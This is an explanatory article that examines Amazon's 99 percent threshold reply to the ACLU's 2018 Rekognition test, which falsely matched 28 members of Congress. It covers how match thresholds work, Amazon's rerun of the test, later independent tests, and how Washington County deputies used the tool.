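# Amazon's 99 percent threshold reply to the ACLU's Rekognition test of Congress

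## The ACLU test and how a match threshold works

On 26 July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California reported that Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, had wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to arrest photos of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted matches that were too weak. The ACLU had counted every pair of faces that Rekognition scored at 80 or more out of 100, but Amazon recommended 99 for police work. Amazon also ran a similar search at 99 and found no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

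Rekognition is a cloud service for analysing images and video, sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computing division. Anyone with an account can use it. According to BuzzFeed News, the ACLU reported in May 2018 that Amazon had been pitching the service to police, and that Washington County, Oregon, and Orlando, Florida, had used it since 2017. Civil rights groups, shareholders and some Amazon employees then pressed the company to end such sales, and the Congressional Black Caucus wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The ACLU wanted Congress to suspend all police use of face recognition, and in its test, members of Congress took the place of the people police search for.

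### The test of July 2018

Snow (2018), a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, described the method in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU first loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into Rekognition as the gallery, the stored set of faces to be searched. It then submitted a public photo of every sitting member of the House and Senate as a probe, the photo of the person to be identified. It left the match settings at Amazon's default, so Rekognition returned any face in the gallery that scored 80 or higher. The test cost $12.33. The 28 members on the published list are three senators and 25 representatives. Fifteen of the 28 are Democrats and 13 are Republicans.

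The test wrongly matched 28 of 535 legislators, an error rate of about 5 percent, as *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018) reported in the New York Times. That is the rate per person searched. The test compared each legislator's photo with 25,000 faces, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. At least 28 of these, or about two in a million, produced a wrong match. The rate per person was much higher than the rate per comparison because each legislator had 25,000 chances of being wrongly matched.

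An outside expert, Joshua Kroll, checked the results. BuzzFeed News identified and interviewed Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The ACLU did not publish the photo set, however, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes bans on the technology, complained in *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* (2019) that the ACLU was still refusing to share its data. The Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies, objected in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) that the ACLU never gave the scores or ranks of the false matches. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the 28 matches scored 81 or 98, or how many a higher threshold would have removed.

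The Security Industry Association also objects that the ACLU gave no sign of having put genuine photos of the members into the gallery, so any face Rekognition returned was bound to be wrong. That is true, but it is a weak objection to the count of 28, because Rekognition should return nothing when a person isn't in the gallery, as it did for the other 507 members. The design does, however, prevent the test from measuring how often Rekognition misses people who are in the gallery.

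### Who the false matches were

Snow reported that nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20 percent of Congress. The Security Industry Association puts the count at 11 of the 28, or 39 percent. The published names appear to include 12: six members of the Congressional Black Caucus and six people (Espaillat, Gallego, Gomez, Grijalva, Gutiérrez and Torres) listed in the Congressional Hispanic Caucus roster that MacKinney (2017) compiled for National Journal. Snow did not explain how the ACLU classified members, but a difference of one person has little effect on the percentage.

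These percentages describe the members whom Rekognition falsely matched. Each member's risk is the number of false matches in a group divided by the number of members in that group. Members of colour made up 20 percent of the 535 members, or 107 people, and 11 of them were falsely matched, roughly one in ten. Among the other 428 members there were 17 false matches, or one in twenty-five. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 115th Congress* (2018) supports a count of 113 members of colour, with members of more than one ancestry counted once, and their rate is still about one in ten. If the errors had fallen evenly, five or six of the 28 would have been members of colour. Chance alone would produce 11 or more in only one or two of every hundred such tests.

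Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* incorrectly gives 39 percent as the error rate for non-white members. That rate would have meant about 42 false matches among them, more than the test produced in total.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish than its size. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, suggested that the arrest photos had skewed the result. This is plausible, because if people of colour are overrepresented in a gallery, a Black or Latino legislator has more potential lookalikes in it and will get more false matches, even if the software is equally accurate on every pair of faces. Gizmodo replied that police search exactly this kind of gallery, so the same skew would occur in real use. Both points can be true. Since the ACLU did not publish the racial make-up of its 25,000 photos, nobody can tell how much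 of the gap came from the gallery and how much from Rekognition.

The figures for women deserve more attention than they got. Snow cited research showing that face recognition is less accurate for darker-skinned faces and for women, and wrote that the test supported this concern. But according to Roll Call's *Amazon Facial Recognition Mistakes 28 Members in Mugshot Test* (2018), only one of the 28 was a woman, Norma Torres of California. Congress had 112 women that year, so fewer than one in a hundred of them were falsely matched, compared with about one in sixteen of the men. A gallery made up mostly of men would explain that difference, which is one more reason to be careful about inferring the software's biases directly from this test.

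### From a photo to a score

AWS describes how Rekognition matches faces in a service card, a public document on the product's design and limits, which covers the version current in October 2024. The software locates the face in the photo, cuts out the head and turns it upright, then converts the result into a face vector, a long list of numbers that represents the face. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that in systems of this type, developers train a neural network on many photos of many people until it produces similar numbers for two photos of the same person, despite differences in light, pose, expression and age, and different numbers for photos of two people.

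Finally, Rekognition compares the probe's vector with a vector from the gallery and computes a similarity score from 0 (very little similarity) to 100 (very high similarity). The gallery holds only vectors, not pictures. A search repeats this comparison across the whole gallery and returns the faces whose scores reach the threshold, which is the lowest score the user will accept, with the highest scores first. If the user doesn't set a threshold, Rekognition uses the default, which is still 80 percent according to *SearchFacesByImage*, AWS's current technical reference for this kind of search.

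A search can go wrong by returning a false match, which links the probe to a different person, or by missing someone who is in the gallery. The invented example below shows five searches, each with only one gallery face that is at all similar to the probe.

| Search | Same person? | Similarity score | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 99.6 | Correct match | Correct match |
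| B | Yes | 96.2 | Correct match | Miss |
| C | No | 91.5 | False match | Correctly returns nothing |
| D | Yes | 88.0 | Correct match | Miss |
| E | No | 83.1 | False match | Correctly returns nothing |

At a threshold of 80, the user finds all three people who are in the gallery but also gets two false matches. At 99, both false matches disappear, but so do two of the three correct ones. A threshold of 95 would do better here, with no false matches and one miss. No threshold gets all five searches right, because the wrong face in search C scores higher than the right face in search D. An old or blurred photo can easily lower a correct match's score that much.

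How much the two groups of scores overlap depends on the software and the photos. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested a different product, made by the French company Idemia, on a gallery of about 180,000 photos (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale gave no false matches and no missed matches. At a threshold of 2010, 5 percent of the searches for people who were not in the gallery returned somebody, and at 7727 the software missed 5 percent of the people who were there. The search photos were mostly sharp and well posed. Police often have worse ones, and the US standards agency, NIST (2019), found that for at least 5 percent of images the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to tell from a false match, so a high threshold would discard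 those correct answers.

### Why 99 is not a 99 percent chance

Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* carried Amazon's full statement of 26 July 2018, which explained confidence thresholds as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". This explanation wrongly implies that a face returned at 99 has a 99 percent chance of being the right person. The score comes from the two photos alone, while the chance of a correct identification also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the person was among them.

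Some made-up figures show how much a match's similarity score can differ from the chance that the match is correct. Suppose that photos of two different people score 99 or above once in a million comparisons, and that police run 1,000 searches on a gallery of 25,000 faces. That makes 25 million comparisons and about 25 wrong faces at 99 or above. If 500 of the 1,000 people are in the gallery and 450 of them score 99 or above, then 450 of the 475 faces returned are correct, or 95 percent. With the same software and threshold, if only ten of the 1,000 are in the gallery and nine of them score that high, nine of 34 are correct, or 26 percent. In a test like the ACLU's, where apparently none of the people searched for were in the gallery, every returned face is wrong, whatever its score.

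A match score also has meaning only within the product that produced it. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, illustrates this in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's software scores the pair at 6803.72 and another's at 0.4118, and both scores are strong matches. An older product gives 0.562, which is a failed match. Rekognition's scale happens to run from 0 to 100, which makes its scores look like probabilities.

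AWS has since moved away from its 2018 wording, though not consistently. Its service card says that Rekognition does not decide whether two faces match. The customer's workflow decides, by an automatic rule with a threshold, by human judgement, or by a mix of the two. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, an AWS page for the general public, warns that even 99 percent similarity does not guarantee a match, but it also calls the score a measure of how likely two faces are to be the same person. The technical reference still describes the threshold as the minimum "confidence" in a match. The change in the service card affects who seems responsible for a wrong match. It looks like the product's mistake if Rekognition reports a likelihood, but if Rekognition reports only a similarity, the mistake belongs to whoever set the threshold or looked at the faces.

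### Searches with no threshold

Instead of setting a threshold, a user can limit what a search returns by asking for a candidate list, which ranks a fixed number of the closest faces in the gallery. Grother's slides show the difference using one search with eight scores, from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator reviews all eight faces with a candidate list of that length, but only one if the system returns just those scoring above 3.0.

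Rekognition allows either approach, since the maximum number of faces and the threshold are separate settings. A user who asks for five faces with a threshold of 99 gets at most five, and often none. With the threshold at zero, the same user always gets the five nearest faces, provided the gallery holds that many. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, all five faces belong to other people, and the investigator can't tell this from the length of the list. The investigator might be able to tell from the scores, if they are visible and the investigator knows how to interpret them.

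Amazon's advice to use 99 percent therefore has an effect only where the police apply a threshold. The ACLU's test did apply one. The ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018) describes the test as mirroring the way the sheriff's department in Washington County, Oregon, was using Rekognition. Both searched a gallery of arrest photos, but they returned results differently. According to *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the county's system returned the most likely faces however low they scored.

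## What Amazon's rerun at 99 percent showed

Amazon answered the ACLU twice in two days. Its first answer, a statement to Inverse on 26 July 2018, did not dispute the 28 false matches. Amazon argued that a better threshold would probably have improved the results, because 80 percent suits "hot dogs, chairs, animals" and social media but not identifying people. It said it guided customers to use at least 95 percent for police work. It added that police almost always use Rekognition to narrow the field, and that people then review the results.

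The next day, Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, told police to use a 99 percent threshold and to treat any match as one input among several. Wood also objected that the ACLU had not published its data, and suggested that its gallery of arrest photos had skewed the outcome. To support the higher threshold, he reported that Amazon had built a gallery of over 850,000 faces from a dataset "commonly used in academia" and searched it with public photos of every member of Congress. According to the passage quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), the misidentification rate "dropped to zero" at a threshold of 99, although the gallery was 30 times as large as the ACLU's. Michael Punke, who ran public policy at AWS, repeated the result in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, one of the 28 members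 misidentified in the ACLU's test, which made it Amazon's formal position as well as an illustration in Wood's blog post.

Grother of NIST supported Amazon on the threshold, telling Route Fifty that he didn't think anybody would claim the ACLU had set it appropriately.

### How much a result of zero can show

The ACLU got false matches in 5.2 percent of its searches of 25,000 faces. If every comparison is independent and has the same chance *p* of producing a false match, then

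1 − (1 − *p*)^25,000 = 28/535, which gives *p* ≈ 2.15 per million.

At that rate, a search of 850,000 faces has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^850,000, or about 84 percent, of returning at least one wrong person, so Amazon would have wrongly matched about 450 of the 535 members. It reported none, a very large change in the direction it claimed.

The 84 percent is probably too high, because the comparisons are not independent. Some people resemble many others and collect several false matches each, while most people get none. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, using a public benchmark of 3,531 people. At a threshold that allowed one false match in a million, the benchmark's 15.6 million comparisons between different people carried only as much information as 2.7 million independent ones. But even if only a quarter of the expected false matches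 had occurred, more than 100 members of Congress would have been falsely matched.

Zero false matches in 535 searches is also consistent with a small false match rate. If 0.56 percent of such searches produced a false match, Amazon would still have had a 5 percent chance of seeing none. At that rate, a police force running 1,000 similar searches would get five or six false matches on average.

How quickly false matches disappear as the threshold rises from 80 to 99 depends on how scores are distributed among the rare pairs of strangers who score that high. Most pairs of strangers score near zero. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), 300 pairs of different people averaged 0.94 out of 100 on Rekognition, and none scored above 10. The ACLU's false matches were extreme exceptions, and 300 pairs are far too few to show how such high scores are distributed.

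### The gallery changed along with the threshold

The ACLU searched arrest photos at an 80 percent confidence threshold, and Amazon searched an academic dataset at 99 percent. Wood wrote that the error rate "dropped", but he gave no result for the academic dataset at 80 percent. The only figure available for comparison was the ACLU's, which came from different photos. The rerun therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the higher threshold rather than the change of photos.

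An academic gallery could easily have been less demanding than the ACLU's. Researchers usually collect such datasets from the web, and developers often train face recognition software on the same collections. Software trained on someone's photos has learned to distinguish that person from everyone else, so it gives that person's lookalikes lower scores. Dai and colleagues estimated the effect by removing the people a model had probably trained on from the test and running the same model again. With the threshold reset to allow one false match in a million, the model's miss rate rose almost 14-fold, because it needed a higher threshold to reject lookalikes of unfamiliar people. Wood didn't name Amazon's dataset, an omission much like the one he had criticised the ACLU for, so it is unknown whether Rekognition had trained on the faces in it.

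Wood's complaint about the arrest photos makes the switch harder to defend. If the make-up of a gallery can materially change the results, as he argued, then so can replacing the gallery. A rerun meant to support advice to police should have used the kind of photos that police search, and Amazon knew that they search arrest photos. In June 2017 it had published a blog post with Washington County that taught readers to search such photos, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Biometric Update added that Wood gave no assurance about how Amazon kept its customers from using a skewed gallery.

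Two years later, the consumer technology site Comparitech ran a test that kept the photos the same and changed only the threshold. For *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*, it searched for American and British politicians in four random sets of 25,000 arrest photos and averaged the results.

| Test | People searched for | Gallery | False matches at 80 | False matches at a higher threshold |
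|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, 2018 | 535 members of Congress | 25,000 arrest photos | 28 | Not reported |
| Amazon, 2018 | All members of Congress | Over 850,000 faces from an academic dataset | Not reported | 0 at 99 |
| Comparitech, US | 530 members of Congress | 25,000 arrest photos, four sets | 32 on average | 0 at 95 |
| Comparitech, UK | 1,429 members of Parliament's two houses | The same four sets | 73 on average | 0 at 95 |

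Comparitech's test is much better evidence for Amazon's main claim than Amazon's own test. Amazon had updated Rekognition since 2018, but at 80 percent the service still wrongly matched 6 percent of the American politicians, close to the ACLU's 5.2 percent. (Comparitech gives the American rate as 13 percent, which does not fit its own counts.) Most of the ACLU's 28 false matches probably also scored below 95 percent, and Amazon's recommended 99 percent threshold would very likely have removed most or all of them.

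Wood's post did not specifically address the racial gap, and a higher threshold did not clearly remove it. Comparitech reported that six of the 12 politicians Rekognition wrongly matched at 90 percent or above were not white, although people of colour made up about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of Parliament. Twelve people are too few to give a reliable rate, and the arrest photos may again explain part of the difference.

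### What the iBeta figures mean for a large gallery

AWS now cites a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, in the service card for Rekognition. iBeta used sharp, well-lit photos of uncovered faces and divided them into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition scored at least 99.99988 percent of the pairs of different people below the threshold in every group, and at least 99.97185 percent of the pairs of the same person above it. AWS gives no iBeta results for a threshold of 99.

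The first figure is a rate per comparison and leaves 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. If one face is compared with 300,000 arrest photos, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0000012)^300,000, or about 30 percent. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, the worst group's rate applies to every face in the gallery, and the police photos are as good as iBeta's.

Comparitech's results suggest a much lower figure. Its searches made about 196 million comparisons and produced no false matches at a 95 percent threshold, whereas iBeta's worst rate would have produced about 235. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of a false match in a gallery of 300,000 would be at most about half a percent. One possible explanation is that iBeta compared people only with others of the same skin tone and gender, who are more likely to look alike, but AWS does not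 describe how the laboratory paired them. The version of Rekognition and the photos may also have differed. Because the estimates are so far apart, a police force would have to test the service on its own photos to learn its error rate, which AWS now advises customers to do.

Independent tests of Rekognition are rare. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* that NIST does not test cloud services. They compared Rekognition with four other cloud services on recent photos of celebrities and Olympic athletes, and Rekognition was among the three most accurate. They compared pairs of photos and did not search a gallery, so their results do not include a false match rate for a police search.

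Knott and colleagues also ran the 2024 version of Rekognition on the celebrity photos they had collected in 2022. It did better than the 2022 version had on the same photos, so they concluded that Amazon had probably changed the underlying model. A 99 percent threshold may therefore let through different faces from one year to the next, even if the customer changes nothing.

### The missing miss rate

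Wood reported only the number of false matches, which was zero. Software that never returned a match would also have produced no false ones, so this result alone can't show that 99 percent is a good threshold. That would also require a miss rate, which is how often the software fails to match someone who is in the gallery. Amazon could have measured it by adding a second photo of each member of Congress to the gallery. Comparitech acknowledged that its own test didn't measure misses either. In Washington County, a 99 percent threshold would have hidden one correct match, which scored 96.03.

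With good photos, a high threshold may cause few missed matches. iBeta's figures imply at most about three misses per 10,000 pairs at a 95 percent threshold, and official portraits of politicians are also clear and well posed. Police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. Studies of fixed thresholds on such images used other software, so they can indicate the direction of the problem for Rekognition but not its size.

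The drop can be severe when the search photos are poor. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues set a threshold using good arrest photos, then searched with degraded versions. In the worst conditions, the software found fewer than 2 percent of the people in the gallery. It still returned nobody in nearly all searches for people outside the gallery, so a police force looking only at false matches would have thought the system was working very well.

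Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) used computer-generated faces and galleries of 167 to separate the effects of different photo defects in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. Blur and low resolution increased misses the most, but false matches were most common when the photos were close to their original quality, probably because a clear photo raises the scores of lookalikes as well as of the right person. This suggests that a high threshold is most useful with clear photos and causes the most misses with poor ones.

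With extremely poor images, a threshold may both reject true matches and accept false ones. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a widely used open-source system correctly accepted 96.9 percent of pairs of the same person when the eyes were ten pixels apart. At five pixels, it accepted only 18.8 percent of those pairs and wrongly accepted about two-thirds of the pairs of different people. The second result conflicts with what Pangelinan and colleagues found. A threshold that works on portraits of legislators may therefore offer little protection on a very small face from a camera.

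Amazon's other assurance was that people review the results. Grother told Route Fifty that investigators with enough time can set the threshold near zero and work through a ranked list. He gave the example of the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, where the suspect would not give his name and officials searched for his photo in the state's database. He said a high threshold becomes necessary when there are more searches than the available staff can check. A high threshold can also help reviewers, since they see fewer lookalikes and so have fewer chances to choose one. But careful review is also a good reason to accept a lower threshold and miss fewer people, so Amazon's assurance about review does not support its case for 99 percent.

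### The same argument against the MIT study

In January 2019 Wood used the threshold argument again, against a study of a different function. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Deborah Raji had tested how well commercial services tell men from women in photos. Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time but made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood replied that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates features such as gender or a smile, and that their results were not a reliable measure of facial recognition, which matches one face with another. He also objected that they had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not reported a confidence threshold. He wrote that AWS had run its own gender test on more than 12,000 images from six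 ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. In a second face-matching test, he reported, AWS had compared photos from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, a dataset of a million images, and found no false matches at the 99 percent threshold.

Wood named the dataset this time, but again gave no miss rate and no result at a lower threshold. More importantly, the face-matching test did not address the MIT study. If facial analysis and face matching are as separate as Wood insisted, a perfect matching result cannot refute a finding about gender. His gender test was relevant, but AWS ran it on a newer version of the software, so both its result and MIT's could be correct.

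The distinction between the two functions is sound, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation defended it in its *Note to Press* (2019), complaining that nearly all the press coverage had confused them. The researchers disputed how much the distinction excused. Buolamwini (2019) argued that police and other customers can abuse such services however accurate they are. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that in April 2019 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, criticised Amazon's response. They argued that the two functions can be directly or indirectly related, depending on how a company builds them, and that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", as quoted by Biometric Update.

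Errors in guessing gender are a good reason to test face matching on the same groups of people, but they don't measure how often matching fails. Direct tests of matching have since had mixed results. Knott and colleagues found that Rekognition's matching errors were markedly higher for Asian women among celebrities. The pattern was different among athletes, so the researchers cautioned that much of the apparent bias probably came from the photos.

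## How Washington County's deputies used the scores

In June 2017, thirteen months before Amazon told police to use a 99 percent threshold, its blog published a guest post showing a much lower setting. Its author, Chris Adzima, was an analyst at the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, just outside Portland. He explained how the office had built a search tool for its deputies and included the code. In the public records request *Anaheim Rekognition*, Martinez quotes a December 2017 email in which a police supervisor in Anaheim, California, told the sheriff's office about finding the post while the Anaheim force was considering another company's product.

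### The tool in Amazon's blog post

Adzima (2017), in *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, described loading about 300,000 booking photos taken since 2001 into Rekognition. He then built a web page and a mobile app for searching them, each of which returned up to five faces. The web code set no threshold, so Amazon's default of 80 percent would have applied. In one of the post's examples, a search for a man who had walked out of a hardware store with unpaid goods returned four faces, all above 80 percent, which fits that default because the search could have returned five. Route Fifty (2017) also gave 80 percent as the minimum, though it wrongly described the score as a rate of accuracy.

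The code for the mobile app set the threshold at 0.85. POGO reads this as 85 percent, which is presumably what Adzima meant. But Rekognition's scale runs from 0 to 100, and 0.85 on that scale is below even the average score for two strangers in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. If the app ran the code as printed, the threshold removed almost no matches.

The office tested the web tool on 20 photos of people whose names a detective knew and the staff did not. The staff ran a search with each photo, picked the face they thought looked closest, and were right 75 percent of the time. With so few photos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. The 75 percent figure also combines the software's errors with the staff's.

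### Five faces and no scores

In January 2019 a reporter asked the sheriff's office whether it followed Amazon's advice on thresholds. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," its spokesperson replied, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client*.

Two months later, journalists from the Washington Post, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owned, spent two days with the deputies. According to their report, also published in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, the tool had changed since 2017 and now showed deputies five faces for every search, without scores. Adzima explained that when a search had returned nothing, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong. He had also added a purple "scanning" animation that had no function and was inspired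 by television police dramas.

The spokesperson's statement cannot be quite right technically. If the office had set no threshold, the default would have applied, so the office must have set one at or near zero to get five faces every time.

The county's searches were much looser than the ACLU's test, which Amazon had criticised as too loose. Searching for all 535 members of Congress with the county's tool would have returned five faces for each member, or 2,675 in all. If none of the members had ever been booked into the county jail, all of them would have been wrong matches.

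Deputies logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, or about three a day. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* adds that more than 150 officers made them, an average of about seven each. Shepherd (2018) reported in *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* that emails obtained by the ACLU mentioned as many as 20 uses a day, but deputies can only have reached that number on the busiest days.

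In one case, a woman took an $11.99 tank of welding gas from a hardware store without paying. A detective searched for her face using the store's video and got a possible match, and the office flagged her licence plate. Three months later a narcotics officer spotted the car, and deputies arrested her. She said she had needed the gas to fix her car, which suggests the match was correct.

The office credited the software with dozens of arrests, but the Post's public records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned it. Deputies did not have to record a search in an arrest report. One detective, who found the tool helpful about three-quarters of the time, explained that "we don't tell people how we catch them". Outsiders therefore cannot count how many arrests began with a search, or how many searches led deputies to the wrong person. A wrong match could affect someone who was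 never arrested, because deputies sometimes used a result to look up a person's Facebook page or visit their home.

### Why an office might want no threshold

The office had better reasons for dropping the threshold than deputies' confusion over empty results. One of its slides, which the ACLU obtained through a records request, shows a correct match at 96.03 that a 99 percent threshold would have hidden. The threshold might also have hidden a match in Adzima's post, which scored above 95 and came from a blurred, high-angle image of a man using a stolen credit card. The office chose both examples to show the tool working, so they don't establish how often a 99 percent rule would hide the right person.

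The workload also suited a candidate list. At three searches a day, deputies had time to look at five faces each time.

According to Gizmodo, Amazon's own documentation also allowed police to go below 99 percent in situations that "benefit from a larger set of potential matches", such as finding missing persons. An anonymous source familiar with the county's system told Gizmodo that deputies used it in cases from theft to homicide. Almost any investigation benefits from more candidates, so if the exception covers the theft of a gas tank, the 99 percent rule applies to few cases.

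Hiding the scores was a separate choice, and none of this justifies it. The 2017 web code retrieved a score with each face, so the office had the scores and removed them. A deputy who sees that the top face scored 96 and the next one 12 has a good reason to look harder at the first. If all five score below 20, the person is probably not in the gallery or the photo is very poor. In that case, the tool could have shown the five faces with a warning that none was close, which would also have reassured deputies that it was working.

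### Leads, not matches

The office and Amazon answered that the threshold mattered little because people made the decisions. The office told Gizmodo that it had regarded the results only as leads, never as "matches", and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Its spokesman told The Register (*Folks are shocked*, 2018) that a deputy had to verify independently that each lead was worth investigating. Wood called Rekognition one input to a "100 percent human-driven investigation". POGO quoted an AWS spokesman who spoke approvingly of officers "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

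The hardware store theft of 2017 partly supports this. Rekognition returned four men, one of whom looked familiar to the staff. A detective found a picture of him on Facebook, in which he had many of the thief's features and was wearing the same hoodie. Of these, only the hoodie was new evidence, because Rekognition had already selected him for looking like the thief.

The office was less careful elsewhere. Adzima repeatedly calls the results matches in his post, and he told SiliconANGLE (2018) that he could identify people "with a high level of certainty" if they had been in the county's jail. In February 2018, in its reply to the ACLU of Oregon's *Public records request related to the Amazon Rekognition facial recognition service* (2018), the office acknowledged that it had no policy on face recognition. It adopted one in late April, more than a year after deputies began using the tool.

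Training consisted of an emailed copy of the policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed a search with a booking photo of O.J. Simpson, the Black former football star, that had returned a white man with a beard. The slide's conclusion was that the system "still requires human interpretation". This is good advice, but the example is too easy because anyone would reject that result. A wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest when the face closely resembles the suspect's.

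The office also let deputies search with artists' sketches. Amazon told the Post that this broke no rules, but that it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence" of the results. Washington County's deputies could not do so because their tool did not show the confidence. Human review is also weaker with a sketch, because the reviewer must compare the booking photo with an artist's version of what a witness remembered instead of a photo of the suspect. However, the office said it had used a sketch only in a demonstration, never in a real case, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*.

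Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, told the Post he worried that once a deputy picks a face and investigators have a name, they may stop asking who committed the crime and start looking for evidence that the computer was right.

### How well people catch false matches

Two studies from 2026 tested human judgement on the kind of lookalike that face recognition finds. Neither used Rekognition or police officers.

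Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, showed pairs of photos to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, chosen using one of four commercial face recognition products. Three pairs showed the same person, and nine showed different people whom the product would have wrongly matched at a loose, medium or strict threshold. Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the loose false matches, which would pass a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000 comparisons but not one allowing one in 10,000. They accepted 21 percent of the strict false matches, which would pass even a threshold allowing one in 100,000. They recognised only 67 percent of the pairs that did show the same person, so human review can also lose good leads.

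Amazon's combination of a high threshold and human review should produce far fewer false identifications than review alone, even though reviewers accepted a larger share of the false matches that passed the strictest threshold. In a million comparisons, the loosest of these thresholds would let through 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accepted 8.5 percent of them would pass 85 wrong faces. The strictest would let through about ten, and reviewers who accepted 21 percent would pass about two. The researchers picked the hardest pairs in each group, so the real numbers would probably be lower, but the gap is very large.

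The county relied only on the deputies' review. In a gallery of 300,000 faces, about three strangers would look enough like the person in the search photo to pass the one-in-100,000 threshold. If that person had never been in the county's jail, about three of the five faces on the deputy's screen would be at least as similar as those in the study's strict group. This estimate assumes clear photos, similar software and no repeat bookings, and the county's searches often met none of these conditions. Still, it suggests that an untrained reviewer would find it hard to judge a list of the nearest faces from a large gallery.

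The volunteers, like the deputies, saw no scores. Edakoth and colleagues withheld them because earlier research had found that knowing the software's output can sway a reviewer. That is a reasonable argument for hiding scores, though Adzima gave a different one. Even without scores, a deputy knew that the software had selected all five faces.

Trained people make mistakes with such lists too. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which professional examiners got about 70 percent right when comparing a photo with the eight most similar passport photos. It also cites another in which longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks, which counts in favour of the county's limit of five.

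Their own experiment tested a later safeguard, the witness. They had 104 students learn a man's face from several photos and then look for him in a lineup of six. Most of the lineups replaced him with the closest lookalike that a face recognition program had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos. The other five photos were fillers, men who resembled the man less closely.

| Gallery searched for the lookalike | Lineups shown | Students who picked the lookalike | Students who picked a filler | Average for each filler |
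|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| About 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% |

A lookalike from the two smaller galleries drew only slightly more picks than an ordinary filler, while one from the largest gallery drew more than twice as many as the average filler. Such a pick does not independently confirm the face recognition search, though police might treat it that way, because both depend on the same resemblance. Indiana now bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

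The experiment used only eight target faces, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, so gallery size may not explain the whole jump. Washington County's gallery was more than 12 times as large, but total size matters less than how many people in a gallery belong to the same group as the person searched for, and all the photos in the experiment showed Black men. There is also no evidence that the county put faces from Rekognition into lineups. The study tests the general claim that later steps in an investigation will catch a false match, and finds that one common step often does not.

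### The limits of one customer's record

When the Post visited, both deputies and public defenders said nobody had yet challenged an arrest in the county on the grounds that the match was mistaken. That counts in the sheriff's office's favour, particularly because the public defenders agreed. But a defendant can hardly dispute a search that the arrest report leaves out, and lawyers there were only beginning to see facial recognition mentioned. An innocent person whom deputies investigated and then dropped would have had nothing to challenge in court and might never have known about the investigation.

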